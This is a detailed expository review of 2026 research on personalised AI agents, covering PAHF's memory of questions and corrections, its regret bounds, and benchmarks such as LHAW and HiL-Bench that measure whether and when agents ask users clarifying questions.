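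In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults about their lives and values for about an hour. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, most of them multiple-choice, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer to each question was right 40.7% of the time. The sample was small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three points unlikely.

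To find out why some predictions on the multiple-choice questions were wrong, Su and colleagues had another model check the interview transcripts behind them. In 85% of cases, it found nothing that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The follow-up questions did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported personality types. But knowing that someone values loyalty, for example, isn't enough to predict what they would do when two friends need help at once.

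These findings are compatible with GATE's better results. Li, Tamkin and colleagues asked people about stealing bread and predicted their judgements on the same topic, whereas Su and colleagues asked about a person's life in general and then predicted decisions the interview had not mentioned. The gain from a single similar advertisement also suggests that questions should resemble the decision to be predicted.

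Su and colleagues recommend asking people how they handled past trade-offs like the ones to be predicted. They had already asked 26 of the participants four fixed questions that partly followed this approach, including one about a forced compromise. Accuracy was 39.4% with those questions and 40.2% with the tailored ones, so questions may need to resemble the actual decision much more closely to help.

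## How PAHF combines questions, corrections and memory

An interview before the first task cannot reveal preferences that the user develops later. Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), which Liang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is a method for agents that keep learning as they work. The agent asks a question when a request is unclear, accepts a correction when it gets something wrong, and keeps notes of what it learns from both. MemPrompt also stored corrections, but it only added entries to its table. PAHF can rewrite old notes, which matters when the user's preferences change (preference drift).

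### From a request to a revised note

For each request, an agent using PAHF goes through five steps:

1. It retrieves the few notes about this user whose embeddings are closest to the request and the scene. A language model summarizes whatever is relevant in them.
2. Using this summary, the agent either acts or asks the user a question. In the experiments it could ask only one question per task.
3. After the agent acts, the user can correct it.
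4. A language model checks whether the user's answer or correction contains any personal information, and discards it if not.
5. Otherwise, the model condenses it into a note and finds the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them into a new text that replaces the old one. If not, it adds a separate note.

The last step depends on finding the right note. If Avery, one of the simulated users, says "I prefer coffee now," the new information should replace the note about Avery's favourite drink. If the similarity falls below the threshold, the memory will contain two contradictory notes. Merging can also go wrong, because the merging prompt includes an instruction to combine the old note with the new information but no rule for conflicts. Another prompt has the model look for phrases that signal a change, such as "now I prefer".

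### Herbal tea, iced tea and coffee

Avery first asks for their favourite drink. A herbal tea, a coffee, an iced tea and some rice cakes are within reach, and the agent has no notes yet. It asks which of the three drinks is Avery's favourite and stores the answer, herbal tea. The next time Avery makes this request, the agent brings herbal tea without asking.

By then, the summary the agent uses describes herbal tea as Avery's "favorite morning drink", although neither the request nor the answer mentioned the morning. "Morning" may have come from another exchange, or the model may have invented it. If Avery asked again in the evening, the agent might wrongly conclude that the note didn't apply.

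Preferences in this test often depend on circumstances. In another published run, the agent's notes show that Avery generally prefers herbal tea but wants iced tea when thirsty. Liang and colleagues do not print the exchange that led to this exception, but Avery may have mentioned being thirsty, received herbal tea and objected. Because the objection resembled the existing note about herbal tea, the model would then have merged the two into a rule with an exception.

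Then Avery starts to prefer coffee. Avery repeats the request word for word, and the note makes it look clear, so the agent brings herbal tea. Avery explains that coffee is now the favourite and asks for it instead. The agent revises its note and brings coffee the next time.

In the run with the exception, Avery says at this point that their preferences have "completely flipped", but mentions only herbal tea and coffee. The agent's next summary leaves out iced tea. Avery may still want it when thirsty, but the agent doesn't ask.

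### Two propositions and a theorem

Liang and colleagues also give mathematical reasons for using both questions and corrections. Suppose a user makes *T* requests, one per round, and each has one right action. The loss *L*ₜ is 1 if the agent gets round *t* wrong and 0 otherwise, so the losses add up to the number of mistakes. The user's preferences change at most *K* times. A round is ambiguous if the agent's best guess, given everything it has seen so far, would be wrong with at least a fixed probability ε₀. The share of ambiguous rounds is γ.

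The results describe how the number of mistakes grows, ignoring constant factors. *O*(*T*) means at most some constant times *T*, and Ω(*T*) means at least some constant times *T*.

The first proposition concerns corrections. If no rounds are ambiguous and preferences change at least once, an agent that never uses corrections makes

𝔼[Σ *L*ₜ] = Ω(*T*)

mistakes in expectation in the worst case. An agent that updates its memory after the first mistake following each change makes only *O*(*K*).

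The proof uses an example with two possible actions. The right action switches once, in a round chosen at random, and the agent observes nothing that reveals the switch. By round *t*, the switch has occurred with probability *t*/*T*, so the old action is wrong with probability *t*/*T* and the new one with probability (*T* − *t*)/*T*. The agent's best strategy is to take the old action for the first half of the rounds and the new one for the rest, which leads to *T*/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 rounds.

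The second proposition covers the case where preferences stay the same but a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous. An agent that never asks questions makes Ω(γ*T*) mistakes. Another agent can ask up to *k* questions on each ambiguous round, each with *m* possible answers. If every answer divides the remaining chance of a mistake by at least *m*, this agent's expected number of mistakes on those rounds is *O*(γ*T* · *m*⁻ᵏ).

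The theorem combines the two. It measures regret, *R*, which is how many more mistakes the agent makes than an oracle that always knows the user's preferences. The oracle makes none, so the regret is simply the agent's number of mistakes. An agent that asks on ambiguous rounds and updates its memory after the first mistake following each change achieves

𝔼[*R*] = *O*(*K* + γ*T* · *m*⁻ᵏ).

For example, suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, 30% of them ambiguous, and the user's preferences change three times. If the agent asks two questions per ambiguous request, each with four possible answers, the bound is 3 + 300/4² = 21.75, or about 22 mistakes, ignoring constants. The bound is 78 with one question and 303 with none. With five questions it is about 3.3, and nearly all of that comes from the three changes. In this model, asking more questions doesn't reduce the mistakes caused by changes,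 because the agent asks only when it knows that it is unsure.

Liang and colleagues call questions and corrections complementary. The agent asks questions to fill gaps it has noticed, and corrections fix wrong beliefs it is confident in.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The second proposition assumes that users always answer truthfully and without error. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task they were supposed to want done. Attempts with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others 0.29. Suppose each answer in the example above had a 9% chance of misleading the agent, and a misled agent always made a mistake. Two questions per request would then cause about 52 mistakes on the 300 ambiguous requests, more than twice the total predicted by the bound, and asking more questions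 would cause more mistakes.

The assumption about how much each answer helps is even stronger. Liang and colleagues describe the questions as balanced, which suggests that they divide the possibilities evenly, but an even division isn't enough to satisfy the assumption. Suppose Avery is equally likely to want any of 64 drinks. Two questions with four answers each could narrow these down to four drinks, and the agent would still guess wrong 75% of the time. The proposition puts the chance of a mistake at no more than 1 in 16. If all 300 ambiguous requests were like this, the agent would make about 225 mistakes on them instead of at most about 19. Each question removes three quarters of the remaining possibilities, but the agent has to choose among those left, so its chance of a mistake falls slowly until very few remain.

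The assumption holds for Avery's first request, because the agent can name all three drinks in one question. It is less plausible when the agent has several things to find out. Huang and colleagues found that models often stopped asking before they had enough information, and that telling them how many facts were missing barely helped them identify which ones. In guessing games, *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that models' yes-or-no questions became less informative as the list of candidates shrank. A program can divide the candidates more equally by sampling a list of them and choosing the question that splits it most evenly, a method that *BED-LLM* (2025) uses for comparison. PAHF instead leaves the choice of question to the model.

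The bound also requires each correction to reveal the right action. Avery's does, because it names coffee, but real users' corrections are often less helpful. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports 101 pieces of feedback in 223 real conversations with chatbots. Nine were positive. In only 18 of the other 92 did users tell the model how to correct its error, and in 13 they said only that it was wrong. In the rest, they asked for clarification or repeated or rephrased their original request, which may sometimes have supplied the missing information. If only one correction in five revealed the right action, the agent would make about five mistakes after each change instead of one, or about 15 over the three changes.

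Estimates of how often people give feedback vary widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback, some of it remarks such as "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 longer conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more information as feedback, which probably explains part of the difference. Sharma and colleagues also found that 20 people gave more and better feedback when they used an interface designed to help them comment on a chatbot's answers.

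Even imperfect feedback can be useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers that real users had complained about. With the user's feedback, a large model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%. However, an automated judge decided whether each complaint was resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations. The researchers also excluded the kind of feedback PAHF needs, which reflects one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

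The bound allows only one mistake per change, as if one correction revealed everything that had changed. In the household tests, each persona's preferences cover nine categories, including drinks, storage and temperature, and all of them change together. The agent can't learn which shelf to use from Avery's remark about coffee. Even if one correction were enough for each category, the agent would make 27 mistakes over three such changes.

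### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in two simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the agent in the main results. In the household setting, 40 users asked a robot to fetch things or put them away, and the agent chose among four actions. In the shopping setting, the agent shopped for 20 users, each time choosing one of three products or buying nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its features were acceptable, and many of the wrong products had just one bad feature.

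Each setting had four phases:

1. The agent began with no notes and learned each user's preferences from questions, corrections or both.
2. It received new requests from the same users, but no answers or corrections, so it had to rely on its notes.
3. The requests from the first phase returned, but the users' preferences had changed. The agent could learn again.
4. It received new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

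In the household setting, the researchers reversed each user's preferences. A user called Alex, who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, now wanted an energy drink. In the shopping setting, they reshuffled which features each user preferred, accepted or disliked, so some preferences could stay the same by chance. Each household phase had 1,200 tasks, and each shopping phase had 900.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly in the two test phases.

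| Test phase | No memory | Questions only | Corrections only | PAHF (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, before change | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 70.5 ± 1.7 |
| Household, after change | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 68.8 ± 1.3 |
| Shopping, before change | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Shopping, after change | 27.0 ± 0.4 | 56.0 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

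PAHF scored highest in every row, but its lead over corrections alone was small. In the household setting after the change, PAHF scored 68.8% and corrections alone scored 68.3%, a gap smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The paper's text instead gives 67.9% and 70.5%, which its table shows are the results from before the change. When the researchers repeated the household test with other models or a different way of storing notes, PAHF led by 0.5 to 1.7 points after the change.

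These scores understate the value of questions, however, because the agents could not ask any during the test phases. The table shows how good their notes were by then, and an agent can build up good notes through mistakes and corrections alone. Questions were more useful at the start of the first phase, when agents that could ask made far fewer mistakes. The researchers also tracked the average error up to each pass *t* through the learning tasks,

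(1/*t*) Σ *PE*ₛ,

where *PE*ₛ is the share of tasks the agent got wrong on pass *s*. PAHF had the lowest average error in both settings. This measure is closer to the theorem, which counts mistakes made along the way. It is also closer to what Ruth would care about, since she has to eat at whatever time the agent books while it is still learning.

Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. In the household setting, the score of the agent with no memory rose from 32.3% to 44.8% although it had learned nothing, presumably because the reversed preferences were closer to what GPT-4o would guess.

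### When a note stops the questions

After users' preferences changed in the household setting, the agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7%, nine points below the agent with no memory. The confident notes it had written in the first phase still made every request look clear, so it rarely asked questions and kept acting on outdated information. It also received no corrections, so users could not tell it when it was wrong. In all three repetitions of the test, this agent scored between 8 and 13 points below the one with no memory.

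The prompt probably contributed to this. Its four worked examples cover household tasks, and none shows an agent checking whether an old note is still true. In one, the notes list Coke as the user's favourite drink, and the agent fetches a Coke without asking. A different prompt might have led to more questions.

In the shopping setting, the agent that could only ask scored 56.0% after the change, more than twice the score of the agent with no memory. This may be because the asking agent's notes rarely covered every feature of a product, which left it something to ask about. The reshuffled preferences may also have left more of its old notes correct. But the tasks after the change seem to have been easier for any agent with a memory, since the one that learned only from corrections also improved by 28 points. Outdated notes are not always as harmful as they were in the household setting,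 where nearly all of them were wrong at once.

A note in memory can stop an agent from asking a question even if the note was never true. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant made a suggestion about buying audiobooks, and the user didn't accept it but asked when their passport would expire. The memory system recorded the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the supposed preference without asking for confirmation. In another case, adding a label that showed whether the user had agreed to something made two models ask for confirmation again, but a third still went ahead.

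Other research suggests that memory can improve an agent's choice of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested an agent that reviewed its planned questions before asking them. With a memory, the review removed 20% of the questions that a judge had rated least valuable but only 5% of the most valuable. Without a memory, it removed good and bad questions alike. The judge rated only questions that agents had asked, so the ratings could not show whether an agent had failed to ask about an outdated preference.

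*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested directly for this kind of omission. It gave models a piece of remembered information and a new situation, and asked them whether to store the information, use it once, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. Twelve of the 70 test cases called for a question to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized six to eight of them, depending on the instructions, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B recognized zero to four. Even the stronger model missed at least a third, though twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate.

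### Asking about something the agent thinks it knows

The proof of the first proposition rules out questions by assuming that no rounds are ambiguous, so it doesn't show that only corrections can reveal a change. In the example with two actions, the agent's best guess in round 500 of 1,000 is wrong half the time, which makes the round ambiguous by the paper's definition. An agent that allowed for a possible change would have good reason to ask.

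Suppose the agent asked every 50 rounds which action was now right. It would ask 20 questions and make about 25 mistakes on average between the change and the next question, compared with 250 if it never asked. Corrections would be more efficient if the user reliably gave them, since the agent would then make only one mistake. The agent needs some new information after a change, but it could get this from either questions or corrections.

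Research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one it chose, supports regular checks. If the program settles on one option, it won't notice when another becomes better. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that programs designed for changing payoffs therefore usually use forced exploration, which means trying every option from time to time, including those that look worse. In a typical scheme, the number of these trials grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so they take up a smaller share of a longer run. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) finds forced exploration necessary unless the program already tries the inferior options often enough.

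An agent that can talk to its user can explore more easily by asking Avery whether herbal tea is still the favourite than by bringing a coffee to find out. But the bandit results don't account for the user's patience, and a person with hundreds of stored preferences would not want to confirm them all regularly. Checks make most sense for preferences that change often, or where a mistake would be serious and the user might not notice it in time to correct it. Liang and colleagues did not test an agent that made such checks.

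### Revising a note without losing its limits

Once the agent learns of a change, it still has to work out which notes are affected. *PACMI* (2026), a method for managing outdated notes, observes that an outdated note can still be highly relevant to a request, so a similarity search will keep finding it. Other notes may also depend on the outdated one. If a user moves house, for example, the agent should also reconsider its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about the user's commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 such conflicts and found that they often failed to recognize when one change made related notes invalid. PAHF compares new information only with the most similar note, so a change with wider effects could leave other outdated notes in place.

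Rewriting notes seems to help agents keep up with changes in a user's preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user who gave up spicy food and pork and took a liking to Cantonese dishes. One memory system kept a running summary and crossed out the old preferences. Another retrieved the past records most similar to each request and had no way to give outdated ones less weight. Over this user's 20 tasks, the reward was 0.18 higher with the running summary.

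But a rewritten note can lose the conditions under which it applies. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed four simulated users over 99 sessions each. Each user had 28 preferences about how an agent should help them, such as whether it should act without asking first. These sometimes differed between work and personal life, and five of them changed during the sessions. The researchers measured how often an agent chose correctly both before and after a change. Agents that kept their notes in one file and read all of it did so 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory and 10.8% to 15.0% for three systems that retrieved similar notes.

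The file made agents worse at separating a user's work preferences from their personal ones. When the two differed, agents with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In a personal conversation, one user had asked the agent to deal with one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models tested then applied it at work, where the user wanted several topics organized together. PAHF could make the same mistake whenever it merges two notes, for instance by dropping "when thirsty" from a note that Avery prefers iced tea when thirsty.

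## Whether current agents ask when information is missing

Liang and colleagues' agents could ask one question per task, but outdated notes often kept them from asking it. Other tests from 2026 leave out memory and give an agent an incomplete task, usually with a way to question the user. Agents tend to do better when they can ask, but most still fail to ask for much of the information they need. How often they ask depends on the model, the task and the software that runs the model.

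### How LHAW makes a clear task unclear

*LHAW*, from the data company Scale AI, presents a method for making complete tasks incomplete and a set of 285 tasks made this way. The original tasks come from three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents answer requests using tools such as databases and search services. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and in SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair real code. The researchers chose tasks that models could do at least partly with full instructions, since failure on harder tasks would reveal little about the effect of missing information.

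A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first picks out pieces of information in the instructions and sorts them into four kinds:

- the goal, or what to produce
- constraints, such as limits and rules
- inputs, such as which file to use
- context, such as the meaning of a company's jargon

It scores each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong guess would damage the result) and for guessability. The priority for removal is

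criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't find the right one elsewhere. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could look for it in the folder.

The model then rewrites the task without one or two of these pieces. In one original task, the agent must use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to "calculate the total earnings for each employee" and save the result as a payroll spreadsheet. The incomplete version names both files and the spreadsheet's columns but omits the calculation.

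Next, agents attempt each rewritten task several times, and the results decide its class:

- **Outcome-critical** (121 tasks): every attempt fails.
- **Divergent** (94 tasks): at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end differently.
- **Benign** (70 tasks): every attempt succeeds, so agents can evidently work out what is missing.

If all attempts end in the same wrong result, another model checks whether the rewritten request is a different but complete task. The researchers discard such cases. For example, "Find all users" is a complete request, even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

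These classes are based on what agents did, which is better evidence than someone's opinion about whether a request is clear. But they depend on the agent. Without asking any questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical code repairs, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

Agents could ask questions through a tool called ask_user, and a simulated user (GPT-4.1 by default) replied. The simulated user could see the original task and what had been removed. It supplied missing details when asked for them but offered no other help. The agents' instructions also warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to use the tool for any missing details. Ruth's agent would get no such warning, so these results probably overstate how often agents would ask on their own.

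### Claude Opus 4.5 with and without questions

On 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved 100% with full instructions, 47% with information removed, and 78% with information removed but the option to ask questions. It solved every task with full instructions because the researchers had kept only tasks that it and two other models could solve. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is more generous than real use, where the first attempt often matters most.

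| Class | Tasks | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 7 | 35 |
| Divergent | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Benign | 20 | 18 | 20 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the outcome-critical tasks, where the agent had little chance of guessing correctly. The researchers deliberately made these half the sample, so the fall from 100% to 47% doesn't show how much incomplete requests harm performance in ordinary use.

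Fifteen outcome-critical tasks remained unsolved even though the missing information was available. Across all tasks, Opus asked at least one question in 188 of its 300 attempts, and 50 of those 188 still failed. A language model judge found badly targeted questions in 68% of these 50 failures and too few questions in 54%.

### Who asks, and what a question gains

Four other models from late 2025 took the same MCP-Atlas test. The last column of the table shows the number of extra tasks solved divided by the total number of questions.

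| Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Able to ask | Attempts with a question | Extra tasks per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 63% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 51% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 93% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 56% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 44% | 0.15 |

*LHAW* gives conflicting figures for two of these columns. It gives Gemini 3 Pro's gain as 26 points in its main results and 31 in a breakdown by type of information. The table uses 26, which agrees with the paper's results by class and by number of pieces removed, and with its gain per question. The paper also gives the share of attempts in which Opus asked as 73%, but the count in its analysis of failures is 188 out of 300, or 63%. Only the lower counts reproduce the printed gains per question. The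 higher percentages may be the share of tasks on which a model asked in at least one attempt.

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about 15 questions for every extra task it solved, while Opus asked about seven, so GPT-5.2 needed about twice as many questions for nearly the same benefit. On code repair, however, GPT-5.2's frequent questions raised its score from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

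Gain per question can also be misleadingly high for an agent that rarely asks. The highest value in the study, 0.24, was for Gemini 3 Pro on the office tasks, where it asked few questions and improved by less than five points. A user would care about the tasks it still failed as well as the interruptions.

The judge sorted faults in the questions into seven types. The most common was poor wording, which it found in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked something and 63% of those where Opus did. Most of the poorly worded questions were compound questions, which ask for several things at once. This may not be a fault, since Ruth might prefer one message about both the time and the number of guests to two interruptions. Poor wording was also about as common in GPT-5.2's failures as in its attempts overall, so it does little to explain the failures.

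Other faults were more closely related to failure. Averaged over the models, the judge found too few questions in 26% of all attempts with a question and in 48% of the failed ones. It found badly targeted questions in 41% and 58%, respectively. GPT-5.2 was the most likely to ask too many questions (38%), and Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to ask too few (31%).

### When a question is worth the interruption

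*LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking: the user has to switch attention, the work is delayed until the user answers, and too many questions wear down the user's confidence in the agent. An ideal agent asks only when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks. The underlying theory goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

Let *L*(*a*) be the loss if the agent takes action *a*, and let *y* be the user's answer. The value of asking is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after hearing the answer:

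VOI = min_*a* 𝔼[*L*(*a*)] − 𝔼ᵧ [min_*a* 𝔼[*L*(*a*) | *y*]].

If *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when VOI > *c*.

Suppose Ruth's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants a table for three and a 30% chance that she wants one for two. A wrong booking would waste 20 minutes of her time, and answering a question would take two. If the agent books for three without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. A reliable answer would prevent that loss, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected loss would be only one minute, so it should book without asking. It should also book without asking at 70% if Ruth were in a meeting and the interruption would take up ten minutes.

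The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are sensible. An overconfident agent can follow it exactly and still ask far too little. For example, if the agent is 99% sure of a table for three when the true chance is 70%, it will value the question at 12 seconds and never ask.

The researchers did not build an agent that calculates this value, but they tested whether a description of the user would change how often Sonnet 4.5 asked. One note described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, another described an assistant's ordinary user, who was busy but available, and a third described an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gains below are increases in the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met, over 300 attempts.

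| User described | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Available user | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

The executive's 124 questions recovered the equivalent of about 50 complete attempts, or 0.4 per question. With no description, the agent asked 62 more questions and recovered about 0.3 of an attempt for each. The supervisor's further 80 questions recovered less than 0.1 each. The rule depends on the gain from the next question, and the average gain per question hides this decline. On these figures, the last 80 questions would be justified only if the user were very patient.

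The model also asked selectively, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical tasks for the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks for the executive. But the notes only described the burden of interruptions, and nobody measured how much they would have burdened a real person.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

*LHAW* removes information from the initial instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) studies gaps that an agent may not find until it has started. Its 300 tasks involve repairing code or writing SQL database queries, and each contains three to five gaps. For example, a request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who answers if the question concerns one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

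The table shows results for four models from early 2026. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a gap. As before, a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when able to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
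| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Code: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Code: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Code: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Success rates fall so steeply partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in 13% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on about 34% of tasks. Opus 4.6's SQL results are close to these figures. Recall better indicates how often these models detect a gap than the success rate does, and none of them reached 40% recall on code repair.

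Another experiment confirmed that the agents could find most of the gaps only after starting work. When Opus 4.6 had the SQL request but could not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An interview before the task would presumably miss many of these gaps.

Trinh and colleagues also examined more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly went ahead on a wrong belief and showed little sign of having noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 was different. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of alignment, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, and it submitted an answer anyway. Better estimates of uncertainty might help the GPT models, but Opus often had the warning it needed and didn't act on it. (The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions.)

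### When the answer arrives

A question can also come too late to be much use. If an agent builds a report by calendar quarter and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, it has to start again. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the idea as

VOI_*d*(*t*) ≤ VOI_*d*(0) · (1 − *C*_*d*(*t*)).

*C*_*d*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on information of kind *d*. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the actions so far depended on the missing information, an answer now can raise it by at most 20 points. This bound assumes that the agent can't undo its work.

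To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and removed the agent's ability to ask questions. They counted how many actions each model needed with full instructions, then ran the incomplete task and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that many actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at asking for it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over models that were current in late 2025.

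| Missing information | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Code repair: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

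On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped only if it was done almost immediately. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet, but no format was specified and the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When a message clarified this at 10%, they produced the right file from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. The benefit of supplying missing inputs declined more gradually, perhaps because agents learned something useful while searching for the right data.

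In code repair, supplying a missing goal at the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes an answer after the halfway point as worse than none, whatever is missing. The summary's claim does hold for some of the MCP-Atlas results. The bound's assumption fits code repair poorly, perhaps because code is easy to revise. Some of the code repairs were also so short that all five messages arrived after the first action.

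Constraints and context are harder to judge. When the instructions for MCP-Atlas tasks left out a constraint, agents solved 12% of tasks whether they learned it at the start or never, so there was no benefit to measure. Every MCP-Atlas task in *LHAW* was solvable with full instructions, so the low score probably reflects differences in setup or grading. The context results come from only five task-model pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on code repair. On the office tasks, agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

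Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which three of the models could choose whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, first asking on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas pattern holds, these first questions came too late to help with a missing goal, but this is uncertain because office tasks showed no clear effect of timing. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often and earlier than Sonnet, it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet.

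### The software around the model

The agents in these sessions received the same warning about missing information as those in *LHAW* and worked on tasks from the same office test. Yet GPT-5.2 asked in only 52% of attempts in these sessions, compared with about 73% in *LHAW*. The difference may be due to the choice of tasks or to the harness, the program that runs the model by assembling the prompt, offering the tools and carrying out the model's actions.

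Huang and colleagues ran every model in *AM-Bench*, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, under each of four harnesses. On tasks with missing information, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs under the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three, Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. The rates differed more between harnesses than between models, but this was reversed when NullClaw was excluded. Each comparison changed the whole harness at once, so it can't show which feature of NullClaw led to the extra questions.

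The harness could also change which agent looked best. In the actual runs, where requests went unanswered, Codex succeeded more often than NullClaw (22.2% to 19.9%). The researchers estimated that NullClaw would lead by 6.4 points if requests were answered.

What was missing mattered as well:

| What is unclear | Runs with a request when ambiguous | Runs with a request when missing |
|---|---|---|
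| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

In one run with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 looked through the available tools, read the policy on file permissions and then, before making any changes, asked which permissions the user wanted and what final action to take. A missing goal is hard to overlook because it leaves the agent with nothing definite to do, whereas the agent can carry on working when a constraint is missing. The researchers estimate that agents' requests reached 37% of the recoverable failures when the goal was missing and only 4% when constraints were.

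The *AM-Bench* tasks may exaggerate this contrast. In a scheduling task, the version without stated constraints told the agent to use any validation material that "appears useful", but the hidden rule prohibited opening it. Few people would ask permission after an instruction like that.

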